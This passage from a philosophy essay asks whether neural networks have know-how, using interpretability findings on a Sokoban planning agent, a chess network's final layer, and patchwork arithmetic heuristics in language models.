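The Sokoban research also shows how internal evidence can decide between explanations that fit the same behaviour. The agent usually takes the shorter of two routes, and Taufeeque and colleagues traced this to the way it forms plans. Each route grows by a few squares at a time from both ends, and the stronger of two competing routes suppresses the other. The shorter one generally wins because its two ends meet sooner. The researchers used this mechanism to make the agent take the longer route. The agent could instead have learned to value short routes, since it lost a tenth of a point for every step in training, but they found no sign of this in the channels that hold the plan.

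A follower of Ryle can rightly point out that taking the longer route is also behaviour, and someone might have found the same case by accident. But here the idea for the test came from knowing the mechanism. Looking inside seems to add mainly this kind of guidance about which unusual cases to try, though it doesn't replace predictions about behaviour.

Knowing how an agent works can also suggest ways to improve it. Taufeeque and colleagues studied a network trained only on 10-by-10 boards. When they strengthened the connections that extend its routes by a factor of 1.4, it solved a level on a 40-by-40 board. Sandmann and colleagues shifted the activations in the chess network's next-to-last layer so that the opponent's threats affected its moves less. It then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 that it had failed before the change and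 failed 129 that it had solved.

Researchers can change a network without understanding it, as the random attention heads show. The chess result is more informative because Sandmann and colleagues had a reason to expect their change to help with these puzzles. They chose its strength and layer by trial and error, but they used other puzzles to do so, and shifts in random directions helped much less.

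### Is the plan the know-how?

If a network can know how to do anything, the Sokoban agent knows how to solve the puzzles, and the channels that hold its routes help it solve them. But the knowledge is not identical to the channels. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same mechanisms in four other separately trained networks of this design, but Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a network of a different design, and people solve Sokoban without any such channels. People and networks could not share the knowledge if it were identical to this structure, just as the glass and the china cup could not both be fragile if fragility were identical to the glass's structure.

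It is more natural to say that the structure is part of the basis of this agent's knowing how, and that the same knowledge could have other bases, than to identify the knowledge with the structure. The structure is only part of the basis because a plan in the channels has no effect unless the rest of the network turns it into moves. Someone who favours identity could choose a more abstract structure that networks of different designs could share, such as any mechanism that searches forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. But a person who solves every puzzle by searching only forwards also knows how to solve them, but lacks that structure.

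The forgotten chess puzzles are harder to classify. If a woman saw a winning sacrifice but lost her nerve and played a quiet move, we would probably say that she knew how to win. The network likewise finds the sacrifice and then drops it. In the puzzles that Sandmann and colleagues selected, it would also favour each later winning move if someone played the first one for it. On this comparison, the preference for safety masks what the network knows how to do, as an antidote masks a poison's power to harm.

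However, the final layer, which discards some checkmates, is also responsible for much of the network's strength. In a tournament between versions of the network that stopped at different layers, the full network had a rating of 2,268, and the version without the final layer had 1,670. We could say that the layer interferes with the network's skill, or that it is part of a skill with some weak spots. Even if we knew exactly what each layer does, we couldn't choose between these descriptions without already having a view about what belongs to the skill.

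### Would a patchwork know how any less?

Many networks seem to be somewhere between Tomas, with his stored replies, and Vera, with her few principles. Sandmann and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Nikankin and others that language models can do arithmetic with a collection of heuristics instead of a general algorithm. For example, one rule might place 47 + 38 between 80 and 90, and another might give its last digit as 5. Together the rules give 85, though neither performs addition.

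Narrow rules can fail in odd places, which is one reason to deny that such a system knows how to add. Yildirim and Paul (2023), in *From task structures to world models*, asked the language model GPT-4 ten times whether it is easier to balance a ball on a box or a box on a ball. It chose the ball on the box every time. When they replaced "ball" and "box" with "sphere" and "cube", it chose the cube on the sphere eight times out of ten. Yildirim and Paul distinguish "instrumental knowledge", the ability to do a range of tasks, from "worldly knowledge", which draws on a model of how things are and behave. GPT-4's answers suggest that it was relying partly on which words tend to occur together.

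But this failure shows up in the model's output, so we don't need to look inside to conclude that it didn't fully know how to compare such cases. A patchwork of rules that makes no more mistakes than a competent person is a harder case. Each rule about sums could apply to thousands of them, and a combination of rules could give the right answer to a sum the system has never encountered, so the rules need not amount to a list of answers. On Davies's account, such a system would tacitly know its narrow rules but not a general rule of addition. That seems right, but it doesn't imply that the system can't add, since a shopkeeper who adds 99 by adding 100 and subtracting one, and has twenty similar tricks, knows how to add.

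The chess network also resembles a patchwork of separate rules. Cruz found that one attention head matters most when a checkmate is near, and that another is more active when it isn't. Yet the first head responds to the same pattern of moves whether the pattern begins with the first, third or fifth move, so it is more general than a rule for one kind of moment. Rules can be more or less general, and there may be no sharp line between a patchwork of them and an algorithm.

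A patchwork of rules therefore knows how to do what its rules cover, however many it needs. But it may fail on cases they don't cover, and its past successes may not show where that will happen. If we knew all the shopkeeper's tricks, we could work out which sums she couldn't do before a customer asked for one.
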